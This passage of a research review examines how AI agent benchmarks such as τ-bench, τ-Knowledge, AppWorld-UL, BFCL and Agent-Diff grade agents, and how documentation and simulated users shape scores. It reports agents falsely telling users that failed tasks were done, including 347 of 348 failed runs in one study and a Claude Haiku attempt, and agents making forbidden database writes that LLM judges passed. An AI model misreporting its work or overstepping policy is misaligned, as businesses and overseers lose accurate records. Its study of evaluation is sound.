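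The sample included 11 *forbidden writes*, in which the agent changed the database although the task called for no change. In a typical case, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that can't be canceled under the policy, and the agent cancels it. The conversation is polite and the customer gets what they asked for, so the judge passes it. The judge passed all 11, and it still passed 10 when Im gave it complete transcripts instead of shortened ones.

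Im also tried stronger judges, and a simple check that uses no language model. This *write check* compares whether the task called for a write action with whether the agent made one. The results below are for complete transcripts, and the last column covers attempts that the annotators considered correct in every respect:

| Grader | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Correct attempts failed, of 55 |
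|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state grading | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

Including the policy document in the prompt barely changed the grades GPT-4.1-mini gave as a judge, but it caused GPT-5.6 Sol to fail most of the correct attempts. A business could therefore get a very high or very low success rate for the same agent by changing the judge or its prompt.

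The two zeros at the top of the table partly reflect how Im defined a forbidden write. An attempt counted only if the agent made a write that the task didn't call for, which is exactly what the write check detects. Final-state grading also catches these cases because an unwanted write changes the database. Both methods use the answer key, which the judges didn't have. The write check doesn't verify that a write was the right one. It missed 29 of the 53 attempts in which the annotators faulted the agent's decision about whether to write, mostly because the agent made an expected write with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

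Final-state grading failed an attempt that people accepted in 11.2 percent of cases and passed one that they rejected in 7.0 percent. So r = 1 isn't strictly necessary for success by human standards either. Keys that are wrong or too narrow would make the grader fail acceptable attempts. Im cites a similar finding by Lù and colleagues, that rule-based graders undercounted successes in tests of web agents.

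None of the four main graders detected policy violations well. Labelling every attempt as compliant would have matched the human labels 68.8 percent of the time, and no grader did better. The two human annotators also found compliance hard to judge, agreeing in 65 percent of cases at first and in 74 percent after they discussed the criteria. Their labels are therefore too uncertain to show which grader judges compliance best.

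LLM judges do better with narrower questions. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, gives its judge one short true-or-false statement at a time, such as whether a file contains a certain fact. The judge agreed with the human consensus on 250 of 278 decisions, or 89.9 percent. The researchers didn't compare the judge's grades with human grades for whole tasks. If a task had five statements and the judge's errors were independent, it would get all five right about 59 percent of the time. Still, this kind of judge can grade a note or an email, which has no single correct database record.

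### Repairs and incompatible versions

τ-bench's maintainers have responded to the audits by repairing tasks and releasing new versions. In March 2026 Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, released τ³-bench with corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The corrections fix wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the grading criteria. Sierra credits many of them to outside audits, especially Amazon's *τ²-Bench Verified*, and several to Anthropic.

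EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, a documentation page for a model-testing tool, puts the number of fixes at more than 75 and lists them under airline, retail and banking. Sierra's list, which has telecom instead of banking, is more plausible because the banking tasks were new in τ³-bench.

The grading rules now also vary by domain. According to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation of its own implementation of the tests, an agent in the telecom domain must both make the required tool calls and reach the right final state. Most banking tasks are graded only on the final database.

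These repairs make each new version more accurate, but scores from different versions aren't comparable. An airline score might come from the original τ-bench, τ-bench Verified, Princeton's 26 tasks, τ²-bench, Amazon's corrected τ²-bench or τ³-bench. GPT-5's scores of 45.3 and 78.9 percent show how much the version can matter. If a new model scores 75 percent on τ³-bench and an older one scored 60 percent on τ-bench, the difference could come from the model, the corrected tasks or both. Researchers have to run both models on the same version to find out. Running one model on both τ²-bench and τ³-bench also takes some care, because they use the same package name and can't be installed side by side.

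## Experiments that change the documentation an agent can read

An agent's score also depends on what it can read. Besides API documentation and a policy document, this can include a *knowledge base*, where rules, prices and instructions are spread over hundreds of articles, as in a company's internal help pages.

A benchmark's builder can include documentation in the prompt at every step or make the agent search for it. τ-bench puts the API documentation and the policy document in the prompt. AppWorld's code-writing agents have to look up the API documentation. In τ-Banking, the banking domain that τ³-bench added, agents have to search a knowledge base for the rules and most of the tools.

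Researchers measure how much the documentation matters by running the same tasks with text removed, added or moved. If an agent scores almost as well without the rules, the score can't show whether the agent follows them.

### Looking up an API in AppWorld

An AppWorld agent uses the ApiDocs app to look up which apps exist, then which APIs an app has, and then how a particular API works.

A user might ask an agent to send $20 to a roommate on Venmo without naming the roommate. The agent has to realize from the list of apps that the phone's contacts might identify the roommate. It then has to use the one-line API descriptions to find the APIs that search contacts and send a payment. The full entries for those APIs give the exact names of the inputs.

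Chen and colleagues instruct their agents to read an API's documentation entry before calling it. Their version of AppWorld lets the agent message the simulated supervisor, but if the agent asks how an API works, the supervisor replies, "Find it yourself using the APIs provided for you."

The function-calling agent does most of its searching before the task begins, when it lists the APIs it might need. The prompt's example list, for the question about the most-liked song in the supervisor's playlists, has three APIs from the Supervisor app and three from Spotify. An agent with only those six has little chance of choosing the wrong app. It still has to call them in the right order and read every page of playlists, but the test no longer measures whether it can discover halfway through that it needs another function.

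Chen and colleagues' code-writing agents usually scored higher than their function-calling agents. The difference doesn't show that looking things up helps, because the code-writing agents could also use loops and keep results in variables.

When there are too many tools to list, an agent has to find their documentation through a search system. In *LiveMCPBench*, agents search for tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. In half of the errors that the researchers classified, the search system returned an unsuitable tool. Another 13 percent came from search queries that didn't match what the task needed, and 18 percent from wrong use of a tool's inputs. The researchers attribute the first group largely to the search system, so a model's score on this benchmark partly measures a component that the model's developer didn't build. AppWorld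 gives agents complete lists of APIs, so overlooking one is the agent's own error.

### Removing τ-bench's policy document

In 2024 Yao and colleagues tested two models with and without the policy document in the prompt. The agents kept all their tools. These are the percentages of attempts that passed:

| Model | Retail, with policy | Retail, without | Airline, with policy | Airline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
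| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

The paper's main results give GPT-4o 35.2 percent in the airline instead of 33.2, a difference of one task in 50.

GPT-4o kept 93 percent of its retail score without the policy. Yao and colleagues conclude that most of its retail successes came from using the tools with common sense. The shop's functions also enforce some of the rules. For example, the exchange function rejects an order that hasn't arrived, even if the agent doesn't know the rule. The airline's booking function, however, accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. The number of free bags depends on the customer's membership and cabin class, and the agent can learn the allowance only from the policy document.

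A pass in retail is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows rules. GPT-4o passed 61.2% of retail tasks with the policy and 56.8% without it, so having the policy made it only 1.08 times as likely to pass. On airline tasks, it was 3.1 times as likely to pass with the policy.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks. Without the policy, GPT-4o passed only about five tasks per run, so it failed at least 14 or so of those 19, presumably by granting requests that the airline doesn't allow. The policy probably helped GPT-4o in large part by stopping it from acting.

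Removing the rules hardly changed GPT-3.5's score on the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues take this to mean that the model couldn't process the rules even when it had them, though a score of 10.8 percent also has little room to fall.

These figures describe models from 2024 on tasks that still had the errors Cuadron and colleagues later corrected, and a newer model may rely on the policy more. Still, an agent in these tests could pass more than half of the retail tasks without reading the policy.

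### A bank whose tools appear only in its documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) made such shortcuts much harder. Its simulated bank, τ-Banking, has a knowledge base of 698 documents containing about 195,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), or very roughly 150,000 words.

The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, under unguessable names such as `apply_credit_card_account_flag_6147`. To use one of these, the agent has to find its name, unlock it and then call it. The 97 tasks require an average of 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents each.

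In one task, a customer named Yuki Nakamura wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The bank's instructions for such requests are in one of the documents. The agent first has to check whether the account is old enough to close and whether it has open disputes, pending replacement cards or unpaid debt. It finds that Yuki owes $75 and, once Yuki agrees, pays this from Yuki's checking account. It then checks the bank's records for an earlier closure request in the past year, asks why Yuki wants to leave, and logs the reason. Since Yuki has had the card for three years, the agent should offer to waive the fee for a year.

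Yuki will accept this offer but doesn't know it exists and never asks for it. An agent that closes the card as requested fails. The correct solution uses seven of the hidden tools.

Shi and colleagues varied how agents accessed the documents. In the table below, the search results come from agents that searched the documents as files from a command line, which was the best search method for each of these models. The models used a high setting for reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts.

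| Model | No documents | All 698 in the prompt | Agent searches | Right documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 11.9% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3% | did not fit | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 11.1% | 15.7% | 33.2% |

Without documents, agents passed almost none of the bank's 97 tasks, and two of those tasks only check that the agent doesn't invent an answer when it has no information. In the shop, GPT-4o lost only about four points without its policy. The bank's tasks clearly can't be solved by common sense. But part of the drop occurs because an agent without the documents doesn't know the names of the hidden tools, so it would fail even if it could guess every rule.

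### Finding information and using it

The usual summary of these results is that the best agent solved about 25 percent of tasks by searching and about 40 percent with the right documents in its prompt. Those two figures come from different models. To separate finding from using, we have to compare a model with itself. If p_search is its score when it searches and p_docs its score with the right documents supplied, its failures split into two parts:

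1 − p_search = (1 − p_docs) + (p_docs − p_search)

The first part consists of the failures that remain when the agent is given all the documentation it needs, and the second consists of the additional failures that occur when it has to search for that documentation.

Claude Opus 4.5 failed 75 percent of attempts when it searched for documents. When it was given the right documents, its failure rate fell by 15 points, to 60 percent. GPT-5.2 also failed about 75 percent of attempts when it searched, but its rate fell by only 7 points, to 67 percent. The two models look equally good from their search scores alone, but a better search system would help Opus more, while GPT-5.2 mostly needed to act better on what it had read.

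An agent can fail even when it has the right documents. In another task, a customer named Jordan Chen wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank doesn't open business accounts for anyone with a closed account, and a new savings account requires a checking account at least 14 days old. Jordan's only other checking account is 12 days old. The agent has to combine rules from separate documents, explain the problem, and open both new accounts before closing either old one.

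The split is less clean than the formula suggests, because supplying the right documents also spares the agent from deciding which ones matter. GPT-5.2 passed only 12 percent of attempts when its prompt contained all 698 documents, even though it didn't have to search for any. The 680 or so documents it didn't need evidently made the tasks harder.

Shi and colleagues also measured how many of the necessary documents each agent found. With the same search tool, which looked for documents similar in meaning to the query, Opus found 57 percent of them and GPT-5.2 found 43 percent. Yet GPT-5.2 passed more often, at 23.5 percent compared with 18.3 percent for Opus. So missed documents don't fully explain why agents score lower when they have to search. Opus may have retrieved more irrelevant text, or GPT-5.2 may have found the documents that mattered most.

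The grade also doesn't measure how long the customer waited. At the command line, GPT-5.2 averaged 26 minutes per task and Opus averaged three.

Scores have risen since. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a page of later results, lists GPT-5.5 at 37.4 percent. Sierra let the models choose among keyword search, search by meaning and a command line. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, and GPT-5.2 made 19.4. According to Sierra, the strongest agents searched again whenever the customer brought up something new, such as a medical emergency, while the weakest searched once at the start.

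Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a page of independently run tests, lists even higher scores of 51.3 percent for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7 for Grok 4.6 and 50.5 for Muse Spark 1.3. These agents had to search for documents, yet they beat the 40 percent that Opus reached with the right documents in its prompt. An agent must use information correctly to pass, so the best models have probably become better at both finding and using it.

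I would be less sure of that if the tasks had become easier. The benchmark does have versions, and *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback, reports using version 1.0.1. Neither Sierra nor Artificial Analysis gives a newer score for agents supplied with the right documents, so we can't repeat the split for current models.

### Documentation for software that models already know

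An agent may also work without documentation because its model learned the API in training. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested this with copies of four real services: the messaging app Slack, the file store Box, the project tracker Linear and Google Calendar. The copies accept the same requests as the real services, and the agent writes short scripts to send them.

Nine models attempted 224 tasks, three times under each of these conditions:

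- **No docs.** The prompt has about 400 tokens, with the name and web address of the service and general instructions. The agent has to try requests and see what works.
- **Relevant docs.** The prompt also contains the API documentation of the service that the task uses, which takes 3,200 to 10,000 tokens.
- **All docs.** The prompt contains the documentation of all four services, about 22,300 tokens.

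An attempt passes if the agent made every expected change and no others. Relevant documentation raised the pass rate by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The gain was 14.0 points for Box, 8.4 for Calendar and 6.3 for Linear, but only 0.5 for Slack.

Pysklo and colleagues also calculated a score that gives credit for each expected change, so a task with ten expected changes counts ten times as much as a task with one. An unexpected change still reduces the task's score to zero. Relevant documentation raised this score by only 2.4 points, and the researchers put the probability that it helped at all at 73 percent, although the same attempts showed a firm benefit on the other measure. They suggest that documentation lets agents finish simple tasks but does less for long ones.

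Even without documentation, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, passed 76 percent of attempts. Results on the Box tasks suggest that it may have learned much of the APIs in training. In July 2025, after the training data of most of the tested models ended, Box introduced new API functions for Hubs, its feature for organizing files into shared collections. Thirteen of the 48 Box tasks use Hubs. Documentation raised the weighted score by 19.0 points on those tasks and 3.4 on the rest. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 32 points on the Hubs tasks and nothing on the others.

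In one attempt without the documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed a task that required creating a hub and putting some files in it. It tried an older Box feature called Collections, got empty responses, and reported that it had finished. It used the correct functions and passed when it had the documentation.

Thirteen tasks is a small sample, and these tasks may be harder for other reasons. The pattern also varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing on the Hub tasks, and Llama 4 Scout gained about as much on the old functions as on the new ones. Still, the average difference is large and consistent with models remembering the older functions. If so, a high score on familiar software may reflect memory more than an ability to learn new tools. Pysklo and colleagues recommend including new or invented functions. The functions in AppWorld and τ-Banking are invented.

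Adding the documentation of the three irrelevant services did little harm to the pass rate, which was still 6.8 points higher than with no documentation. On Linear, however, the weighted score fell by an average of 4.0 points. GPT-OSS-120B lost 14.9 points, while Grok 4.1 Fast gained 9.2. τ-Banking provides stronger evidence that irrelevant text does harm, perhaps because its agents had to handle almost nine times as much text.

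### Missing and outdated documentation

These experiments show what a score depends on, but not how agents would cope with a real company's neglected help pages, because the test documents are accurate and well kept. Shi and colleagues had language models create a structured list of the bank's products, fees and rules, and then write the articles from that list, which keeps the articles from contradicting one another by accident. Two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks then checked that each task could be solved from its documents. In one task, the agent finds four notices about special offers, two of them expired, but it can look up the current date and compare, whereas a real help page might simply describe last year's offer.

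*More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) reports that many entries on RapidAPI, the marketplace that supplied ToolBench, lack details such as what a tool does or what type of input it takes. To test how agents cope with incomplete documentation, the researchers first made a complete version for comparison. They filled some of the gaps by hand and had GPT-4o reconstruct the rest using recorded results from the tools.

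Real tools also compete to be chosen by agents. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, points out that when two tools do the same job, an agent chooses between them mainly by their developers' descriptions. AppWorld has one shopping app and τ-bench's agents work for a single business, so neither benchmark tests whether an agent can recognize when a description makes a tool sound better than it is.

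*Experience Rot* (2026) comes closer to the problem of outdated information. The researchers changed how a service worked and compared agents that had no experience with it, agents with valid experience, and agents whose experience predated the change. Some had complete documentation of the current version and others had documentation with gaps:

| Agent's experience | Incomplete documentation | Complete documentation |
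|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| Valid | 100% | 100% |
| Out of date | 23% | 26–49% |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience relied on default assumptions. They succeeded in every run when the service counted January as month 1, but in only 40 percent of runs when it counted January as month 0.

Complete documentation nearly solved the problem for these agents, but not for those with outdated experience. In one case, the tool's definition in the prompt named an input `guests`, but the agent wrote `attendees`, as it had before. An experiment that only adds or removes documentation, with agents that start fresh each time, wouldn't reveal that an agent can act on what it remembers even when the correct documentation is in its prompt.

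The service accepted the outdated calls without returning an error. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done. A check of the stored records would catch these failures, but a business that relied on its agents' reports would count nearly all of them as successes.

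## Experiments in which the agent must ask the user

Some facts are known only to the user, so the agent can't find them in a database or help article. To test whether the agent asks for them, a benchmark has to provide someone to answer.

Letting the simulated user talk freely makes a test more realistic but harder to control. The conversation differs from run to run, so it is harder to tell whether the agent caused a failure. The table shows the main designs. The only benchmark in it not yet introduced is *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an Apple benchmark of phone tasks.

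| Simulated user | Benchmark | Gain in realism | Means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed script | BFCL | Requests arrive one after another | Every agent gets the same messages |
| A language model with a hidden instruction | τ-bench | The user can answer any question | The instruction allows only one correct outcome |
| A language model with tools of its own | τ²-bench telecom | The user can act as well as talk | A simulated phone determines what the user sees |
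| A language model with a fixed set of facts | ToolSandbox, AppWorld-UL | The user answers in natural language | The user knows only what the builder wrote down |

### A script that cannot answer

The third version of the Berkeley leaderboard, BFCL, added conversations with several user messages. Patil and colleagues say their benchmark evaluates, among other things, the ability to abstain, and two of the four conversation categories depend on it. In one, the user leaves out a necessary value, and in the other, the agent lacks a necessary function. The missing value or function arrives one turn later. The other two categories give the agent everything it needs from the start.

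BFCL's script sends the same messages whatever the agent writes, so a run needs no second language model, but the agent's questions go unanswered. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, traced how this affects the score. Suppose the user wants to buy shares but doesn't name the company. The agent should ask which one, so the reference solution for that turn contains no calls. The grader skips every turn with an empty reference solution, so asking scores the same as guessing. If the agent asks again on the next turn, to confirm the company before placing the order, it gets no answer. The whole conversation then fails because the agent made no call on a turn that requires one.

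BFCL's developers checked the skipped turn for eight days in 2024. They then removed the check and decided to grade only whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information.

Liu and Han noticed that BFCL already contains a better test. Each conversation with a missing piece has a twin in which the same request is complete, so they could compare an agent's behaviour on both:

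decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete requests on which it acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back)

Acting here means attempting a call that changes the state. An agent that always acts or never acts has a decision accuracy of 50 percent. On 223 pairs, GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4 percent of the complete requests and did not act on 78.0 percent of the incomplete ones. Its decision accuracy of 80.7 percent was the highest of seven models, although the top five or six were close. Under BFCL's own grading of the same incomplete conversations, GPT-5.4 ranked sixth, with 32.7 percent.

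The researchers then added a short instruction telling GPT-5.4 to act and not to ask questions. Its BFCL score rose by 13.5 points where a value was missing, 16.0 where a function was missing, and 23.5 on the paired requests with nothing missing. Its decision accuracy changed by 1.1 points, well within the margin of error, because it acted more often on both complete and incomplete requests. In about 55 percent of the conversations that changed from fail to pass, the agent without the instruction had asked its question, received the information and then stopped calling tools on a later turn. Much of the gain therefore came from continuing to call tools, but tuning a model for this score would still train it to ask less.

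In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) changed the scripted user so that it answers the agent. It follows simple rules, saying yes to a proposed action if the reference solution contains it and no otherwise. If the agent asks for information, the user repeats the original request. With this change, Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1 to 53.5 percent. It received at least one answer in 101 conversations and passed 29 of them, compared with 11 of the same conversations when the user was silent. Models that hardly ever asked didn't improve. Two small Qwen models asked often but didn't improve either, because they didn't reliably act on the replies.

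Almost none of these questions were requests for permission. In 712 of the 800 conversations, the agent has to do something with serious consequences, such as deleting a file, sending a message or making a payment. No model completed more than 6 of these 712 conversations with permission for every such action. This isn't necessarily a fault in the models, since BFCL has no policy requiring confirmation and its users have usually just explicitly asked for the action.

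### A customer who improvises

τ-bench's simulated customer can answer questions that the task writer never thought of. The language model sees its hidden instruction and the conversation so far, but not the agent's API calls. It also words its messages differently each time, so repeated attempts test whether an agent can cope with small changes in phrasing.

Yao and colleagues describe a customer who wants to exchange a lamp for a less bright one. The agent recommends the wrong lamp, and the customer approves it without checking its features. The researchers argue that real customers also have gaps in their knowledge and that the agent has to cope. That is reasonable when a customer is careless, but less so when the model playing the customer asks for something that contradicts its own instruction, because the expected database is still based on that instruction.

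In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how often the simulated customer makes errors. GPT-4.1 played both customer and agent, and two annotators read each conversation. The customer made errors in 47 of 100 airline conversations and 20 of 50 retail ones. Most were harmless, but 13 percent of the airline conversations and 12 percent of the retail ones contained an error that made the task impossible even for a flawless agent.

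### A customer with a phone to fix

In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the customer has to do part of the work. The agent can look up an account or enable roaming, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. A language model still plays the customer, now with 30 tools for operating a simulated phone. The state has two parts,

s = (s_agent, s_user)

where s_agent is the company's records and s_user is the phone. Each side can call only its own tools, although a change on one side can affect the other. When the agent enables roaming in the company's records, for example, the customer's phone becomes able to roam.

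Suppose a customer has no mobile data. The agent asks what the status bar shows, and the model playing the customer calls a tool and reports that airplane mode is on. The agent asks the customer to turn it off, and the customer calls `toggle_airplane_mode`, which changes the phone's state. The customer model doesn't have to invent what is on the screen, so it has fewer chances to make mistakes. Annotators found customer errors in 8 of 50 telecom conversations, far fewer than in the other domains. Three of those errors made the task impossible, compared with six in 50 retail conversations, but these counts are too small to show a real difference.

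A program builds the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with functions that cause it, functions that repair it and checks that the repair worked. The program generates 2,285 tasks and confirms that the problem in each one persists until the last repair. The benchmark uses 114 of these tasks.

Because the customer acts through tools, Barres and colleagues could also give those tools to the agent and remove the customer. The agent then got a ticket that stated the problem and what counted as solving it. GPT-4.1 passed 34 percent of tasks when it had to guide a customer and about 52 percent when it worked alone. o4-mini passed 42 percent with a customer and about 67 percent alone.

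Having to guide someone therefore accounts for about a quarter of GPT-4.1's failures and just over two fifths of o4-mini's. The other failures remained when the agent controlled everything. Poor communication doesn't explain the whole difference, because an agent working alone has two other advantages. It gets a ticket that states the problem and the goal, which a customer may not do, and it isn't affected by a simulated customer's mistakes.

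In another setting, the agent received the exact steps and only had to carry them out with the customer. Both models improved on their normal scores, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, so working out the repair was also part of the difficulty. When guiding a customer, both models failed nearly all tasks that needed more than seven actions. On these longer tasks, the advantage of working alone shrank from 30 or 40 points to less than 20.

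The customer's personality also affected the results. In some tasks the customer was a patient 41-year-old office administrator, and in others an easily flustered 64-year-old retired librarian. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. Customers with no described personality were at least as hard to help as the librarian, so leaving the personality blank doesn't produce a neutral customer.

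### A user who knows only certain facts

ToolSandbox, whose tasks involve contacts, messages, reminders and phone settings, addresses a simulated user's tendency to make things up. In one task, the user wanted to postpone an upcoming reminder, and the agent asked for more details. The model playing the user had been given only this goal, and it replied that the reminder was about a doctor's appointment, when it was actually to buy a bathing dress.

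Lu and colleagues added a *knowledge boundary* to the prompt, a passage that sets out what the user knows and doesn't know. They then added an example conversation that only the simulated user could see. Annotators checked 1,032 conversations for each version:

| Prompt for the simulated user | Invented information | Failed to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Goal and knowledge boundary | 7.8% | 3.9% |
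| Goal, knowledge boundary and example | 7.0% | 0.8% |

The boundary prevented more than a third of the inventions, and the example nearly eliminated the other kind of error. The combined error rate stayed near 8 percent whether the agent used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the remaining errors shouldn't give any one model much of an advantage.

ToolSandbox also has tasks that the agent can't complete because a tool is missing. The agent loses all credit if it makes a call that would require invented information. On these tasks, a small Mistral model scored 76.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, mainly because the Mistral model often failed to call tools when it should have. τ-bench also rewards an agent for doing nothing when it credits an empty reply as a refusal. Liu and Han's pairs avoid this problem by also testing the agent on a request that it should carry out.

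### How AppWorld-UL makes a question necessary

Chen and colleagues brought the knowledge boundary to AppWorld's nine apps in July 2026. They start from a task that an agent can solve without asking anything, so they know exactly which facts an altered version lacks:

1. They take a test-challenge task with a working Solution.
2. They remove or change something in the instruction or the starting data.
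3. They store the missing facts as question–answer pairs, K = {(q₁, a₁), …, (qₙ, aₙ)}.
4. They adjust the tests, where necessary, to expect the result that the answers lead to.
5. They rewrite the Solution so that it asks the stored questions and uses the stored answers, then run it to check that every test passes.

One *underspecified* task begins with an email from Chad, who has questions about workouts. The supervisor wants to send him a workout note, but the notes app has two, one about a workout plan and one about motivation. According to the stored answer, the right note is the one about motivation. An agent that attaches the first note it finds may well send the wrong one, and it gets no error message.

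In an *infeasible* task, the supervisor forgot to invite someone to the company's anniversary celebration and wants the agent to forward the announcement. The address the supervisor has for this person doesn't exist, so the email app returns an error. If the agent reports the problem, the supervisor supplies the right address. The tests then check that the agent sent the announcement to that address.

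The *need for approval* arises in a version of the task about the brother who wants things from Amazon. The supervisor warns that the brother often forgets to mention items and asks the agent to check back if his Venmo payment doesn't match the total price. The payment doesn't match, and when the agent asks, the supervisor checks with the brother and learns that he also wants a paper shredder. An agent that buys only the items on the original list fails.

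In this task, the supervisor's instruction tells the agent when to ask, as in other approval tasks that Chen and colleagues print. Such tasks test whether an agent notices that a stated condition applies. They provide less evidence of whether it would recognise a risky action without a warning.

The benchmark also combines these problems. In one task the supervisor wants to return "my recent amazon order" but has several. When the agent asks which one, the supervisor says the last 32, which is more than the account contains, and then corrects this to the last four. The instruction also requires approval for gift-wrapped products, and there are two, socks and a ukulele. The supervisor decides to return only the ukulele. The agent has to ask four questions and keep track of every answer.

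### supervisor.message and the interactive scores

The agent asks the user a question by passing it as text to an added API, `supervisor.message`. The call returns the reply, so a code-writing agent can ask in the middle of its work and keep the variables it has already computed.

A language model writes the reply, using a prompt that contains the task, the stored pairs and the conversation so far. If the agent's question matches a stored one, even in different words, the model gives the stored answer in natural language. For example, if an agent reports that the shop doesn't have two of the requested T-shirts, the model can match this to a stored statement that only one is available, and reply with the colours that the supervisor would accept instead. If nothing matches, the model tells the agent to decide for itself, ask something else or give more details.

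Since the model identifies the matching pair, a program can check which questions the agent has asked. This check turns TGC and SGC into *interactive* scores:

I-TGC = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[every test of task i passes and the agent asked every question in Kᵢ]

I-SGC is the share of scenarios in which the agent meets this standard on every variant. An agent that guesses the right workout note without asking passes under TGC but fails under I-TGC. Unlike AppWorld's original scores, the interactive scores also rely on a language model's judgment of what the agent asked.

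The prompt instructs agents to message the supervisor whenever there are several ways to do a task and they can't tell which is right, and gives the example of choosing between several pairs of Nike shoes. It also keeps the original opening, which says the agent's job is to complete tasks "fully autonomously". Chen and colleagues don't test how much these conflicting instructions affect the scores.

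### Results on 516 tasks

The 34 original scenarios each have an underspecified, an infeasible and an approval version with three variants, which makes 306 tasks. Another 210 tasks combine two or three problems. The table gives the percentages for three agents that write code:

| Model | Infeasible, I-TGC | Underspecified, I-TGC | Approval, I-TGC | Combined, I-TGC | All tasks, I-TGC | All tasks, I-SGC |
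|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 60.8 | 35.7 | 48.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.8 | 38.2 | 58.8 | 25.7 | 41.8 | 23.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 51.0 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 20.9 | 38.9 | 21.2 |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score but completed barely more than a third of the combined tasks. It completed about 58 percent of tasks with a single problem, so if a second problem were equally difficult and independent of the first, it would complete about 33 percent of tasks with two. The actual result is close to that, which suggests that combined tasks are harder because they give an agent more chances to miss something, not because they need a separate skill that the models lack.

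### GPT-5.5 with and without the missing facts

AppWorld's longer tasks are hard even when the agent doesn't have to ask anything, so low scores alone don't show that asking is the difficulty. Chen and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5.5 again with all the stored questions and answers in its prompt, and once more with a supervisor who refused to tell it anything. They used I-TGC for the normal setting and TGC for the other two, because counting questions would make no sense there.

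| Tasks | Supervisor tells nothing | Agent must ask | Facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | 8.8% | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Underspecified | 24.5% | 38.2% | 83.3% |
| Approval | 22.6% | 58.8% | 76.5% |
| Combined | 4.3% | 25.7% | 75.2% |
| All | 12.8% | 41.8% | 78.1% |

The same agent had a TGC of 85.3 percent on the original tasks.

The agent's score falls from 85.3 percent on the original tasks to 78.1 percent on the altered ones, even when it has all the facts it needs. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for this 7.2-point drop. First, some alterations add work. In one task, they moved the supervisor's liked songs into a playlist called "favorite", so the agent has to find that playlist before it can collect the songs. Second, the agent has to combine the instruction with a separate list of questions and answers, whereas an original instruction contains everything in one place.

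GPT-5.5's score falls from 78.1 to 41.8 percent when the task stays the same but the agent has to get the facts itself by asking the user. This drop of 36.3 points reflects the combined difficulty of noticing the problem, asking about it clearly and using the reply. It is by far the largest loss, so GPT-5.5 could do most of this work if someone told it what it was missing.

When the agent loses access to the supervisor's answers, the share of tasks it completes falls from 41.8 to 12.8 percent. The drop shows that the answers were useful and that the agent could rarely succeed without them. The tasks it still completes include some where a guess can succeed. If there are two workout notes, for example, an agent that picks one at random will be right half the time.

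The change of measure affects the last two differences. Under plain TGC, the middle score would also include any tasks that the agent completed by guessing instead of asking. The points lost by having to ask would then be somewhat fewer than 36.3, and the points gained from the answers somewhat more than 29.

Underspecified tasks were the easiest for GPT-5.5 when it had the facts, but the hardest of the single-problem tasks when it had to ask the user for them. A likely reason is that the agent gets no warning of the problem. A nonexistent address causes an error, and an approval task specifies what to watch for, but in an underspecified task the agent can find one suitable note and continue without looking for a second.

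### Questions asked and questions missed

Chen and colleagues measure this with *recall*, the share of stored questions that an agent asked. GPT-5.5's recall was 80.4 percent on infeasible tasks, 75.1 percent on approval tasks and 51.0 percent on underspecified ones.

Across the code-writing agents, recall was 100 percent on successful tasks and between 37 and 40 percent on failed ones. The 100 percent figure may mean little. Chen and colleagues say they sorted the tasks by TGC, but if they used I-TGC, successful tasks have perfect recall by definition. The low recall on failed tasks is more informative because it shows that agents often failed without asking for what they needed.

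However, an agent that asks the right questions can still fail to use the answers. On infeasible tasks, the code-writing agents based on Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both had a recall of 81.4 percent, but the Kimi agent's I-TGC was 41.2 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for the Claude agent.

I-TGC doesn't penalise extra questions. Chen and colleagues didn't want to punish an agent that takes a valid but unexpected route and asks a sensible question nobody stored, and they consider it impractical to list every reasonable question in advance. They separately report *precision*, the share of an agent's questions that match a stored one, which was 80 to 91 percent on successful tasks and 40 to 47 percent on failed ones.

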